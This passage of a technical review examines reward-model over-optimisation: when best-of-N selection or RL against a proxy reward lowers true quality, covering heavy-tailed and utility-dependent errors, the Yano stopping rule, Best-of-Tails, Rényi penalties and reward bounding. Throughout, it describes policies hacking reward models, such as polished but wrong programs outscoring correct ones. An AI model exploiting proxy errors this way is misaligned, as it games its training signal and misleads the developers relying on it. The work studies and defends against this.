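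If error and utility aren't independent, a huge shortfall in utility can cancel an equally huge error. Let Z be standard normal, let X follow the power law with α = 3 independently of Z, and let V = Z − X. The score X + V is then Z, which has a light tail even though the error X is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that heavy-tailed errors and utilities can add up to a light-tailed score, but they consider this unusual and don't expect it in practice. It requires some extremely bad responses to get ordinary scores, which may not be so rare. A reward model would make such errors if it gave similar scores to a program with a harmless bug and a program that deletes a company's database.

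Even so, selecting high-scoring responses can work when errors are heavy-tailed in this way. In the example, the error averages 1.5 at every score, so a response with score s has an expected utility of s − 1.5, and higher scores still indicate better responses. The outcome of selection depends on how E[V | U = s] changes with s, which the tail of X no longer determines once V and X are dependent.

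### The over-optimisation puzzle

The best-known evidence that optimising a reward model can reduce quality comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a large "gold" reward model label pairs of responses in place of people, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and optimised against the proxies with best-of-N and reinforcement learning. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-N, the gold score followed the formula

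d(a − b·d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and a and b are constants that change smoothly with the size of the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the experiments also varied the amount of preference data but did not yield an explicit law for it.

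This decline is puzzling if reward models have light-tailed errors that are independent of utility, because utility should then keep rising or level off. Kwa and colleagues think it happens because error and utility are not independent. In their view, a policy optimised for high error may activate features of the proxy that are undesirable under the true utility. They say more research is needed to understand why high-error responses have low utility.

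*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on making best-of-N more cautious, describes a response that fits this explanation. A reward model scored it in the 99.8th percentile of all scored responses to mathematics problems. It gave a long, multi-step solution, but its answer was wrong and it ignored the required format. Long, detailed solutions are often better, so a reward model trained on comparisons can learn to reward the detail itself.

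Kwa and colleagues also offer two other explanations. A better search might find heavy-tailed rewards in open models, or the OpenAI reward models that Gao and colleagues used might have heavy-tailed errors while open ones do not. Later searches found gibberish with very high scores, but a base policy almost never writes such text, so it is unlikely to cause a decline in gold score under best-of-N. Heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's models could cause one. But if errors are independent of utility, best-of-N cannot lower expected utility below the base policy's. A gold score below its starting level would therefore be evidence that errors depend on utility, whether or not they are heavy-tailed.

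Gao and colleagues analysed the case where the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise. In the comments on *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a forum post about the paper, one of them wrote that some of this effect can be separated out cleanly, but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

### Light-tailed errors that do harm

Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility, but selecting only the highest-scoring responses still yields little utility. Utility is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 when utility is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. A response outside that range therefore needs a utility of at least 10 to score 10, which has a probability of about 10⁻²³. A mediocre response, with utility inside the range, needs only an error of about five standard deviations, so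 nearly all responses that score above 10 are mediocre.

The table compares this case with one in which every response has an independent normal error with variance 4.

| Minimum score | Average utility, uneven error | Average utility, independent error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 20 |

With the uneven error, utility falls by more than half between thresholds of 1 and 4, then climbs slowly toward 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, which appears to be a mistake. A response with V = 1 needs a slightly smaller error to pass a high threshold t than one with V = 0, so it is about e^(t/4) times as likely to pass. Most of the selected responses therefore have V close to 1, the top of the mediocre range. The counterexample still works, because utility would grow without limit if the error were independent.

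Gui and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Suppose that V is bounded and that the error is normal with a standard deviation σ(v) that depends on the utility v. If one level of utility has the largest σ, the utility of the best-of-N winner approaches that level as N grows. The reason is visible in the log density of a score s at utility v:

−s²/(2σ(v)²) + s·v/σ(v)² + smaller terms.

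The first term grows as s² and depends on v only through the noise, while the term that rewards high utility grows only linearly in s. At very high scores, a difference in noise therefore outweighs any difference in quality.

Suppose half of all responses are correct (V = 1), with errors of standard deviation 1, and half are wrong (V = 0), with errors of standard deviation 1.5. A response that scores 2 is correct with probability 69%. The probability falls to 60% at a score of 3, 12% at 5 and about two in 100 million at 10. If the errors for wrong responses also had a standard deviation of 1, the probability would rise steadily toward 100% as the score increased.

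Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-N for utilities between −1.73 and 1.73. When the noise increased with utility, the selected response's utility kept rising up to N = 512 in all six settings. When the noise was largest for bad responses, utility eventually fell in four of six settings. The largest drop was 1.94 from the peak, which left utility below that of a random response. In one of the failing settings, the score ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so good average accuracy did not prevent the failure.

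The harm can even be unlimited. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that expected utility can go to minus infinity even when the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of utility. For example, suppose utility V is standard normal. When a response has utility −v, with v above 1, its error is v² with probability 1/(v⁴ + 1) and −1/v² otherwise. All other responses have standard normal error. The error then has mean 0 and variance 1 at every V, and both the error and the score have light tails. But a response with utility −10 has about one chance in 10,000 of scoring 90, while a good response would need an almost impossible combination of utility and error to score that high. Responses that score above 90 have an average utility of about −10, and those that score above 9,900 average about −100.

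Dependence doesn't always do harm, however. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied utility and error that are jointly normal, which rules out uneven noise. If utility has the larger variance, strict selection raises it without limit, whatever the correlation. For a high threshold t, expected utility is approximately

t · (Var V + Cov)/(Var V + Var X + 2·Cov),

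where Cov is the covariance of V and X. With Var V = 1 and Var X = ¼, this is 0.8t under independence, 0.68t when Cov is 0.4 and 1.33t when it is −0.4. A negative covariance helps because a response with a high utility tends to have a negative error, so it needs even more utility to reach the threshold.

They also found a case in which a lighter tail makes selection worse. In this case, utility is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, and the error follows a power law but tends to be large where utility is low. Among responses that score above 100, average utility is about 0.0001 if the error's tail index is 2, and about 0.00000001 if it is 4, the lighter tail. The tail index therefore can't rank reward models by the harm their errors do unless the dependence between error and utility is also known.

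### The best correct answer against the best incorrect one

For problems with checkable answers, Yano and colleagues analyse best-of-N as a competition between two maxima. It returns a correct answer only if the highest-scoring correct response beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose that correct responses have normal scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and incorrect ones have normal scores with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of many normal draws is roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, so the two maxima are about equal when

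μ_c + σ_c·√(2 log N) = μ_w + σ_w·√(2 log N).

Solving for N gives the turnover point

N = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If correct responses have the higher mean but incorrect ones have the larger spread, best-of-N helps at first but eventually fails. With a gap of 1 between the means and 0.3 between the standard deviations, the exponent is 1/0.18, or 5.56, and the turnover point is N ≈ 259. The turnover point is very sensitive to the gap between the standard deviations. It falls to 23 when that gap is 0.4 and rises to about 268,000 when it is 0.2.

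Yano and colleagues describe this N as a rough crossover scale, not the exact best N, and the two can differ widely. If half of all responses are correct and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, accuracy peaks at about 71% near N = 15, is still about 64% at N = 259, and drops below 50% only when N reaches several thousand. In the formula, the maxima are 3.3 standard deviations above their means at N = 259, but the highest of 130 normal draws averages only 2.6 above.

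Yano and colleagues scored correct and incorrect responses with six reward models. Correct responses had the higher mean score in all 18 combinations of reward model and data, and incorrect responses had the larger variance in 16. Both exceptions came from the Skywork reward model built on Qwen3 4B. The table shows some of the combinations, with the turnover point calculated from the formula.

| Problems and language model | Reward model | Mean, correct / incorrect | Variance, correct / incorrect | Turnover N |
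|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | RAMO | −2.8 / −4.0 | 0.49 / 1.4 | 22 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | Skywork, Qwen 8B | 6.4 / 2.5 | 2.2 / 7.5 | 125 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | RAMO | −2.1 / −3.2 | 2.0 / 4.3 | 4 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | Skywork, Qwen 8B | 8.3 / 4.7 | 7.1 / 12 | 25,000 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | Skywork, Qwen 4B | 17 / 11 | 35 / 22 | none |
| MATH, Pythia 12B | RAMO | −5.4 / −7.3 | 3.7 / 6.9 | 38 |
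| MATH, Pythia 12B | Skywork, Qwen 8B | −0.8 / −5.2 | 19 / 20 | far beyond any feasible N |

These turnover points are only illustrative, because each row summarises many problems and the formula assumes normal scores. Most of the score distributions have a longer left tail, so the larger variance of incorrect responses may come mostly from responses that score too low to be selected.

On individual problems, correct responses had a higher mean score and incorrect ones a larger spread in about 71% of cases. But overall accuracy rose between N = 32 and N = 8,192 for all four reward models with tabulated results. With the 8B Qwen version, for example, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 39.5% overall, though it fell from 15.7% to 4.9% on the problems that the paper classes as reward hacking. At practical values of N, the warning pattern is much more common than a decline in overall accuracy.

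Yano and colleagues also turned the formula into a stopping rule. Because the correct responses aren't known during sampling, the rule fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores drawn so far and treats the component with the higher mean as the correct responses. After at least 32 draws, it stops if the other component has the larger spread and the estimated turnover point is no higher than the number of samples drawn. With the 8B Qwen version and a budget of 8,192 samples, the rule saved 28% of the samples and left overall accuracy almost unchanged at 39.4%. On the reward-hacking problems, it raised accuracy from 4.9% to 8.6%, which prevented only part of the decline.

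The rule swaps the correct and incorrect components when incorrect responses have the higher mean, which happened in 11% of cases. This leads to harmful stopping only if correct responses also have the larger spread, as they did in 1.4% of cases. Requiring a gap of at least 1 between the means would reduce that to 0.4%, but would also lower the share of cases in which stopping can help from 71% to 57%.

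### A test on 13 reward models

If responses are labelled, we can check directly whether the highest-scoring ones are good. Gui and colleagues measure this with the tail excess, the average true utility of the top-ranked responses minus the average for all responses to the same prompts. If 60% of all programs work but only 50% of the top-ranked ones do, the tail excess is −0.10. Like best-of-N, the tail excess depends only on the ranking of the scores.

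Gui and colleagues applied it to a public data set with 32 responses per prompt from each of four language models. The five tasks covered mathematics (MATH), science questions (GPQA), general knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro), Python programming (MBPP+) and following instructions (IFEval). Thirteen reward models scored the responses, which gave 65 combinations of reward model and task. Using the top four of every 32 responses, they found a negative tail excess in six combinations, all in programming.

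| Reward model on MBPP+ | Correctly ranked pairs | Tail excess | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 39% | −0.157 | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −0.114 | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −0.068 | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −0.039 | 1 | 4.5 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −0.028 | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −0.014 | 2 | 5.9 points |

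The Starling model is Starling-RM-7B-alpha, the one whose scores for Llama's texts looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues. On these programming problems, best-of-32 with Starling was 16.5 percentage points less accurate than picking a response at random. Kwa and colleagues did not score programs, so the tail could be heavier for programs. But the model ranks most pairs of ordinary programs in the wrong order, so rare, extreme errors are not needed to explain the failure. Best-of-N does not improve accuracy for any N above 1.

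The incorrect programs with the highest scores tended to look polished. Compared with other incorrect programs, they were about 13% longer and more often had valid syntax, a description of the main function and explanatory text around the code. They contained examples or tests less often. These are only correlations, but they are consistent with reward models overvaluing presentation.

The result also depended on which language model wrote the programs. Eurus-7B had a tail excess of +0.130 on programs by Llama 3 8B and −0.127 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The tail excess of each of the other five reward models in the table also changed sign between language models.

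In a separate experiment, Gui and colleagues drew 256 answers per problem on two mathematics benchmarks and scored them with four reward models. Accuracy never showed a statistically clear decline when the reward models received both the question and the answer. It did for one reward model, Tulu 3 8B, when that model received only the answers to MATH problems: accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6 points lower at N = 256. The decline was no longer statistically clear when a placeholder replaced the question in the usual chat format, so the unfamiliar format of the answer-only input may have contributed to it.

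Gui and colleagues tested whether a warning sign in one half of the programming, mathematics and other public data predicts that limiting N will help in the other half. If the tail excess was negative, they capped N at the value that worked best in the first half. Otherwise, they kept N = 32. Repeating this with the halves swapped gave 130 tests in total, and the limit chosen in the first half brought a statistically clear gain in nine of them. The next table compares three predictors by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen test with a clear gain gets a higher risk reading than one without, which is 0.5 for guessing.

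| Predictor | Needs labels? | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail excess | yes | 0.983 | 0.954–0.998 |
| Rank accuracy | yes | 0.972 | 0.927–0.995 |
| Spread of the top scores | no | 0.355 | 0.133–0.589 |

Tail excess was not clearly better than ordinary rank accuracy, and the spread of the top scores was no better than guessing. That spread is not a Hill estimate, but any statistic that uses only the scores ignores which responses are correct. If every correct response were incorrect and vice versa, the scores and their tail would stay the same, but a useful reward model would become a harmful one.

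The cap raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 percentage points in the six combinations with a negative tail excess, and by 0.85 points across all 65. A softer method, which picks randomly from all 32 responses but favours higher-ranked ones, did about as well, gaining 9.2 and 0.68 points. The gains from the cap remained significant for Starling, InternLM2-7B, Nemotron and Eurus after correction for the number of comparisons.

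## Can a tail estimate tell us how hard to optimise?

If the danger is rare responses that the reward model greatly overrates, it seems sensible to optimise hard when the tail is light and gently when it is heavy. *Best-of-Tails*, by Hsu, Lei and Chen, applies this idea to choosing among sampled responses. It estimates how heavy the tail is for each prompt and uses the estimate to decide how strongly to favour the highest scores.

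### From scores to a choice

The method interpolates between two rules that pick a response at random, with weights that rise with its score r. The more aggressive rule uses the exponential weight e^(r/λ), which is also how the optimal policy under a KL penalty reweights the base policy. As λ shrinks, the rule turns into ordinary best-of-N. The more cautious rule uses the linear weight 1 + r/λ and comes from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), which starts from the finding that best-of-N can get worse as N grows. (Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, have since reopened the question of whether best-of-N is suboptimal.) A single formula covers both rules and everything between them:

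w = (1 + (a − 1)·r/λ)^(1/(a − 1)).

The weight is linear at a = 2 and approaches the exponential as a falls to 1. For each prompt, the method works as follows:

1. Draw N responses, score them, and divide the scores by an assumed maximum so that they lie between 0 and 1.
2. Take the K = √N highest scores and compute κ̂, the average of log[(1 − r₍ₖ₊₁₎)/(1 − r₍ᵢ₎)]. This is the Hill formula applied to the reciprocals of the gaps below 1.
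3. Set a = 1 + κ̂/(κ̂ + κ₀), where κ₀ is normally the median estimate across prompts.
4. Compute the weights and draw one response in proportion to them.

Suppose nine responses score 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the assumed maximum is 10. Dividing each score's distance from the maximum by 10 gives gaps of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for the top three responses and 0.7 for the fourth. The logs of the fourth gap divided by each of the top three are 0.560, 0.336 and 0.154, and their mean is κ̂ = 0.35. With κ₀ = 0.1, a value that Hsu and colleagues use in one illustration, this gives a = 1.78. If λ = 0.1, the top response has a 21% chance of selection, compared with 60% under the exponential rule and 19% under the linear one. This prompt counts as heavy-tailed, so selection is almost as cautious as the method allows.

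### A large estimate means a crowded ceiling

In this method, "heavy" means that many responses score near the maximum. When κ is 10, 79% of responses score above 0.9, compared with one in ten billion when κ is 0.1.

In standard extreme value theory, all of these distributions are bounded, with an extreme value index of ξ = −κ. An estimate of 0.35 from *Best-of-Tails* therefore corresponds to ξ = −0.35, whereas a Hill estimate of 0.35 from raw scores would suggest a power law with α = 2.9. The order is also reversed, since the tails with κ near 0, which the method treats as the lightest, are the closest to having no upper limit.

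The estimate also depends on the assumed maximum, which someone has to choose because an ordinary reward model has no natural ceiling. (Division alone leaves negative scores negative, so many reward models would also need a shift.) The table repeats the calculation for the same nine scores.

| Assumed maximum | κ̂ | a, with κ₀ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 7 | 0.79 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.78 |
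| 20 | 0.13 | 1.56 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1.17 |

If the maximum is the highest score in the sample, the top response has a gap of zero and the estimate is infinite. If the maximum is far above all the scores, κ̂ is roughly the average lead of the top K scores over the next one, divided by the distance to the maximum. Doubling that distance halves κ̂ for every prompt and therefore the median κ₀, so *a* barely changes. The method then measures how spread out a prompt's top scores are compared with those for other prompts, rather than the shape of the tail.

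Because κ₀ is set to the median estimate, a prompt with that estimate gets a = 1.5, and about half of all prompts fall on the cautious side whatever the reward model. We can use the estimate to rank prompts by risk for one reward model, but not to tell whether that reward model is dangerous to optimise.

### The argument for caution when κ is large

Hsu and colleagues justify their rule with an upper bound on regret, the true quality lost compared with the best possible policy. Apart from a sampling error and terms that don't depend on the rule, the bound is

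ε · √E[w²]/E[w] − (gain in proxy reward),

where ε is the typical size of the reward model's error under the base policy. The ratio √E[w²]/E[w] measures how unevenly the rule weights responses. They approximate the bound and conclude that a large κ favours linear weights and a small κ favours exponential ones.

The exact values do not support that conclusion. The next table gives the bound under the paper's model of the scores, with λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2.

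| κ | Weights | √E[w²]/E[w] | Gain in proxy reward | Bound (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | exponential | 1.11 | 0.081 | 0.14 |
| 10 | linear | 1.02 | 0.039 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | exponential | 3.02 | 0.140 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | linear | 1.09 | 0.036 | 0.18 |

Here the bound favours exponential weights when κ is large and linear weights when κ is small, the opposite of the rule. This is because even exponential weights are nearly equal when most responses score near the ceiling, but they put most of the probability on a few responses when high scores are rare. The sampling error would count further against exponential weights at κ = 0.1.

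The discrepancy comes from the paper's approximations. For large κ, its formula for the exponential rule's ratio is 1 + 1/(4λ²κ), which gives 3.5 in the first row instead of 1.11. The formula is accurate only when λ is well above 1, but the experiments vary λ between 0.001 and 1. For small κ, the derivation includes an extra gain of order κ³ from exponential weights but omits an extra penalty of the same order.

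The method could still work for a different reason. If the reward ceiling is far above the sampled scores, a large κ̂ means the top scores are widely spaced, so exponential weights would nearly always pick the highest-scoring response. Optimising more cautiously on such prompts is reasonable if the reward model is often wrong when it scores one response far above the rest.

### What the experiments found

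Hsu and colleagues tested the method with four reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. Three small chat models answered questions with known correct answers from GSM8K, MATH and the college mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters answered the 805 open-ended prompts of AlpacaFarm, where a separate reward model's score stood in for true quality. For each prompt, the team generated at least 4,096 responses, drew samples of up to N = 1,024 from them, and averaged the results over ten trials.

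In general, best-of-N and the exponential rule raised true quality at first and then lowered it. The linear rule avoided this decline but stopped improving early. *Best-of-Tails* also avoided the decline and reached higher peaks than the linear rule. The size of the improvement is hard to judge because the paper reports these results as curves rather than tables of accuracy. The improvement also varied by setting. *Best-of-Tails* beat all the alternatives for Mistral 7B with a Gemma-based reward model on MATH, but it only matched best-of-N in one MMLU setting and ended up close to the linear rule in one GSM8K setting.

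The estimates of κ varied widely across 500 AlpacaFarm prompts with 1,024 responses each. Hsu and colleagues take this as confirmation that a fixed rule is suboptimal. But they compared the method only with best-of-N and the two extreme rules, not with a fixed intermediate rule such as a = 1.5 for every prompt. The improvement could therefore come from the intermediate weights alone. Giving each prompt another prompt's estimate would test this.

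Hsu and colleagues also warn that the estimate can be noisy when N is below 50. At N = 50 the method uses the top seven scores, so κ̂ has a standard error of about 38%, but near the median an error of that size changes a by only about 0.09. Scores that form separate clumps, which they also list as a limitation, may be a greater problem. Correct and incorrect answers could easily produce two clumps, and the top √N scores might then include some from each.

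The method draws all N responses before it estimates anything, so it changes how to choose among them but not how many to draw. Hsu and colleagues suggest stopping early on light-tailed prompts as future work. This would make the method more like Yano and colleagues' stopping rule, which is based on the spread of scores.

### A penalty that grows with rare, large shifts

For training, the corresponding choice is which divergence to penalise. Zhang and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order a,

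D_a(π‖π₀) = (1/(a − 1)) · log Σ π(y)·(π(y)/π₀(y))^(a − 1),

which approaches the KL divergence as a falls to 1. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio π/π₀, so a huge ratio on a rare response costs little. Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio and takes the logarithm afterwards, so one huge ratio can dominate the sum.

The construction from Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues shows how KL and Rényi penalties differ. For the power law with α = 3 and a threshold of 1,000, the new policy produces scores above the threshold 1% of the time, ten million times as often as the base policy. The KL divergence is 0.15 nats, and the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about log(0.01 × 10⁷), or 11.5 nats. Raising the threshold to 100,000, so that the policy exploits rarer and larger errors, lowers the KL divergence to 0.0024 nats but raises the Rényi divergence to 16.1 nats.

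Zhang and colleagues prove that under a Rényi limit of order a, the best policy normally weights each response by (U − s)^(1/(a − 1)) if its score U is above some threshold s, and never produces it otherwise. At order 2, the weight grows linearly with U − s, as in the cautious rule for choosing among samples. At order 10, it grows as the ninth root, so a response a thousand times as far above the threshold gets only about twice the weight.

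For power laws, a tail estimate can indicate which order of divergence is high enough to limit the gain from over-optimisation. When the construction moves a probability of c/t to scores above t, the dominant term in the sum is proportional to t^(α(a − 1) − a). If a is below α/(α − 1), this term goes to zero as t grows, so the exploit requires almost no divergence. If a is above that value, Hölder's inequality limits the gain at any fixed divergence. A tail with α = 3 therefore needs an order above 1.5, and one with α = 1.5 needs an order above 3. In terms of the extreme value index ξ, the order must exceed 1/(1 − ξ). KL divergence, the case a = 1, doesn't limit the gain for any power law. This guidance depends on an accurate estimate of ξ, which the arbitrary zero point of the scores can distort.

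Zhang and colleagues prove their own guarantee only for sub-Weibull scores, which exclude power laws. The guarantee is finite but very loose. With θ = ½ and order 2, its upper bound on the gain is about 335 times their measure of the scores' size even at zero divergence, where the true gain is zero.

### Training with heavier tails

Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 by training on scores raised to powers of 1, 6, 8 and 10. In the same experiment, a KL penalty failed to prevent over-optimisation for powers above 1. Each run lasted up to 1,500 steps, and the penalty weight β was always 1. A stronger reward model evaluated the results on 128 other prompts.

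Under the Rényi penalties, the stronger evaluator's score typically rose and then levelled off instead of collapsing, at every order and power. The same contrast appeared in their token-scrambling attack, where they tried orders 2 and 4.

These results agree with the theory, but the comparison favours the Rényi penalty. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so with β fixed at 1, a higher order penalises the same policy at least as much and sometimes far more. A KL penalty with a larger β might also have prevented the collapse. A fairer test would tune β separately for each penalty and compare the best evaluator scores. The Rényi divergence estimates also used only 16 prompts, which is few for a quantity that depends heavily on rare shifts. With one response per prompt, an exploit that appears in 1% of responses would be absent from 85% of such samples.

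A robustness check made the tail heavier by adding random noise to the scores instead of raising them to a power. The evaluator's score again levelled off under Rényi penalties. The paper describes instability under KL for this kind of noise too, but the runs in its appendix cover only Rényi orders 2 to 10, so they don't show that KL would have failed.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound for best-of-N. Its Rényi divergence from the base policy is at most log N at any order, so the proxy reward has the same (log N)^(1/θ) limit on its growth as in their result for maxima. They conclude that best-of-N avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart, but the bound covers only the proxy reward. If a stretched-exponential error with θ = ½ is independent of a bounded utility, the selected response's proxy reward grows only as (log N)², yet the response's expected utility still returns to that of a random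 response.

### Bounding the reward

A more direct remedy is to limit the reward itself. If the reward is capped at 20 and ordinary rewards are around zero, producing an extreme response 1% of the time adds at most 0.2 to the average. With a bounded reward, the optimal KL-penalised policy also multiplies any response's base probability by at most e^(R/β), where R is the range of the reward. For a reward between 0 and 1, that factor is about 22,000 at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.01 it is e^100, which is too large to constrain the policy in practice.

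The bound has to apply to the reward for each response. Kwa and colleagues warn against maximising a bounded function of the average reward, such as a sigmoid of E[U], because a policy can still push the average very high with rare, extreme responses. Once the function is close to its ceiling, the policy can improve its objective only by reducing the KL divergence, and true utility returns to its base level.

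*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of limiting the reward when training Gemma 2 2B with PPO for one pass through a public preference data set. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judged the trained model's responses against those of the same model before reinforcement learning. A win rate of 50% means no change.

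| Reward used in training | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Standardised with the running mean and s.d. | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped to one s.d. around the running mean | 0% | 3,096 |
| Log of a centred sigmoid | 48% | 1,556 |
| Rescaled to 0–1 with the running minimum and maximum | 67% | 1,159 |
| Centred sigmoid | 71% | 1,207 |

Clipping failed completely here, probably because its limits follow the running mean, so the upper limit rises as the policy scores higher. Fixed upper limits helped in a separate test, as did raising the KL penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1.

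The centred sigmoid is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the probability that a judge would prefer the new response to the reference. A lead of 5 points gives a reward of 0.993 and a lead of 26 points gives almost exactly 1, so the policy gains almost nothing from the larger lead. This loses little real information, because human comparisons barely constrain such large score differences.

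But bounding the reward was not enough on its own to prevent reward hacking. A sigmoid shifted to the right, which is flat at first and then rises steeply, has the same limits but still led to reward hacking later in training. Applying an increasing function to the reward doesn't change which responses score highest, so nonsense that outscored a good answer before shaping still outscores it afterwards.

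These results also don't show that a heavy tail caused the original failure. Fu and colleagues didn't measure the tail, and they attribute much of the sigmoid's benefit to stabilising the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future reward. Large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable. In further tests with four base models, the sigmoid helped consistently with two algorithms that use a critic but had a smaller effect with GRPO, which doesn't use one. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO, so bounding the reward might have helped less in their experiments.

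The best shape for a reward also depends on what developers do with the model's outputs after training. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proves that if they apply a procedure such as best-of-N, the optimal policy comes from ordinary KL-penalised training on a transformed reward.

Bounding the reward is riskier when it measures the real goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. Suppose one strategy earns 1 on 99 days out of 100 and loses 200 on the other, while a second earns 0.5 every day. The first loses 1.01 a day on average. If the developers clip daily rewards to between −1 and 1, its average reward becomes 0.98, higher than the second strategy's 0.5. Clipping removes the heavy tail, but the agent learns to treat a loss of 200 as a loss of 1. Researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip changes in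 score to the same range, which Kwa and colleagues consider acceptable when the score is not the real goal.
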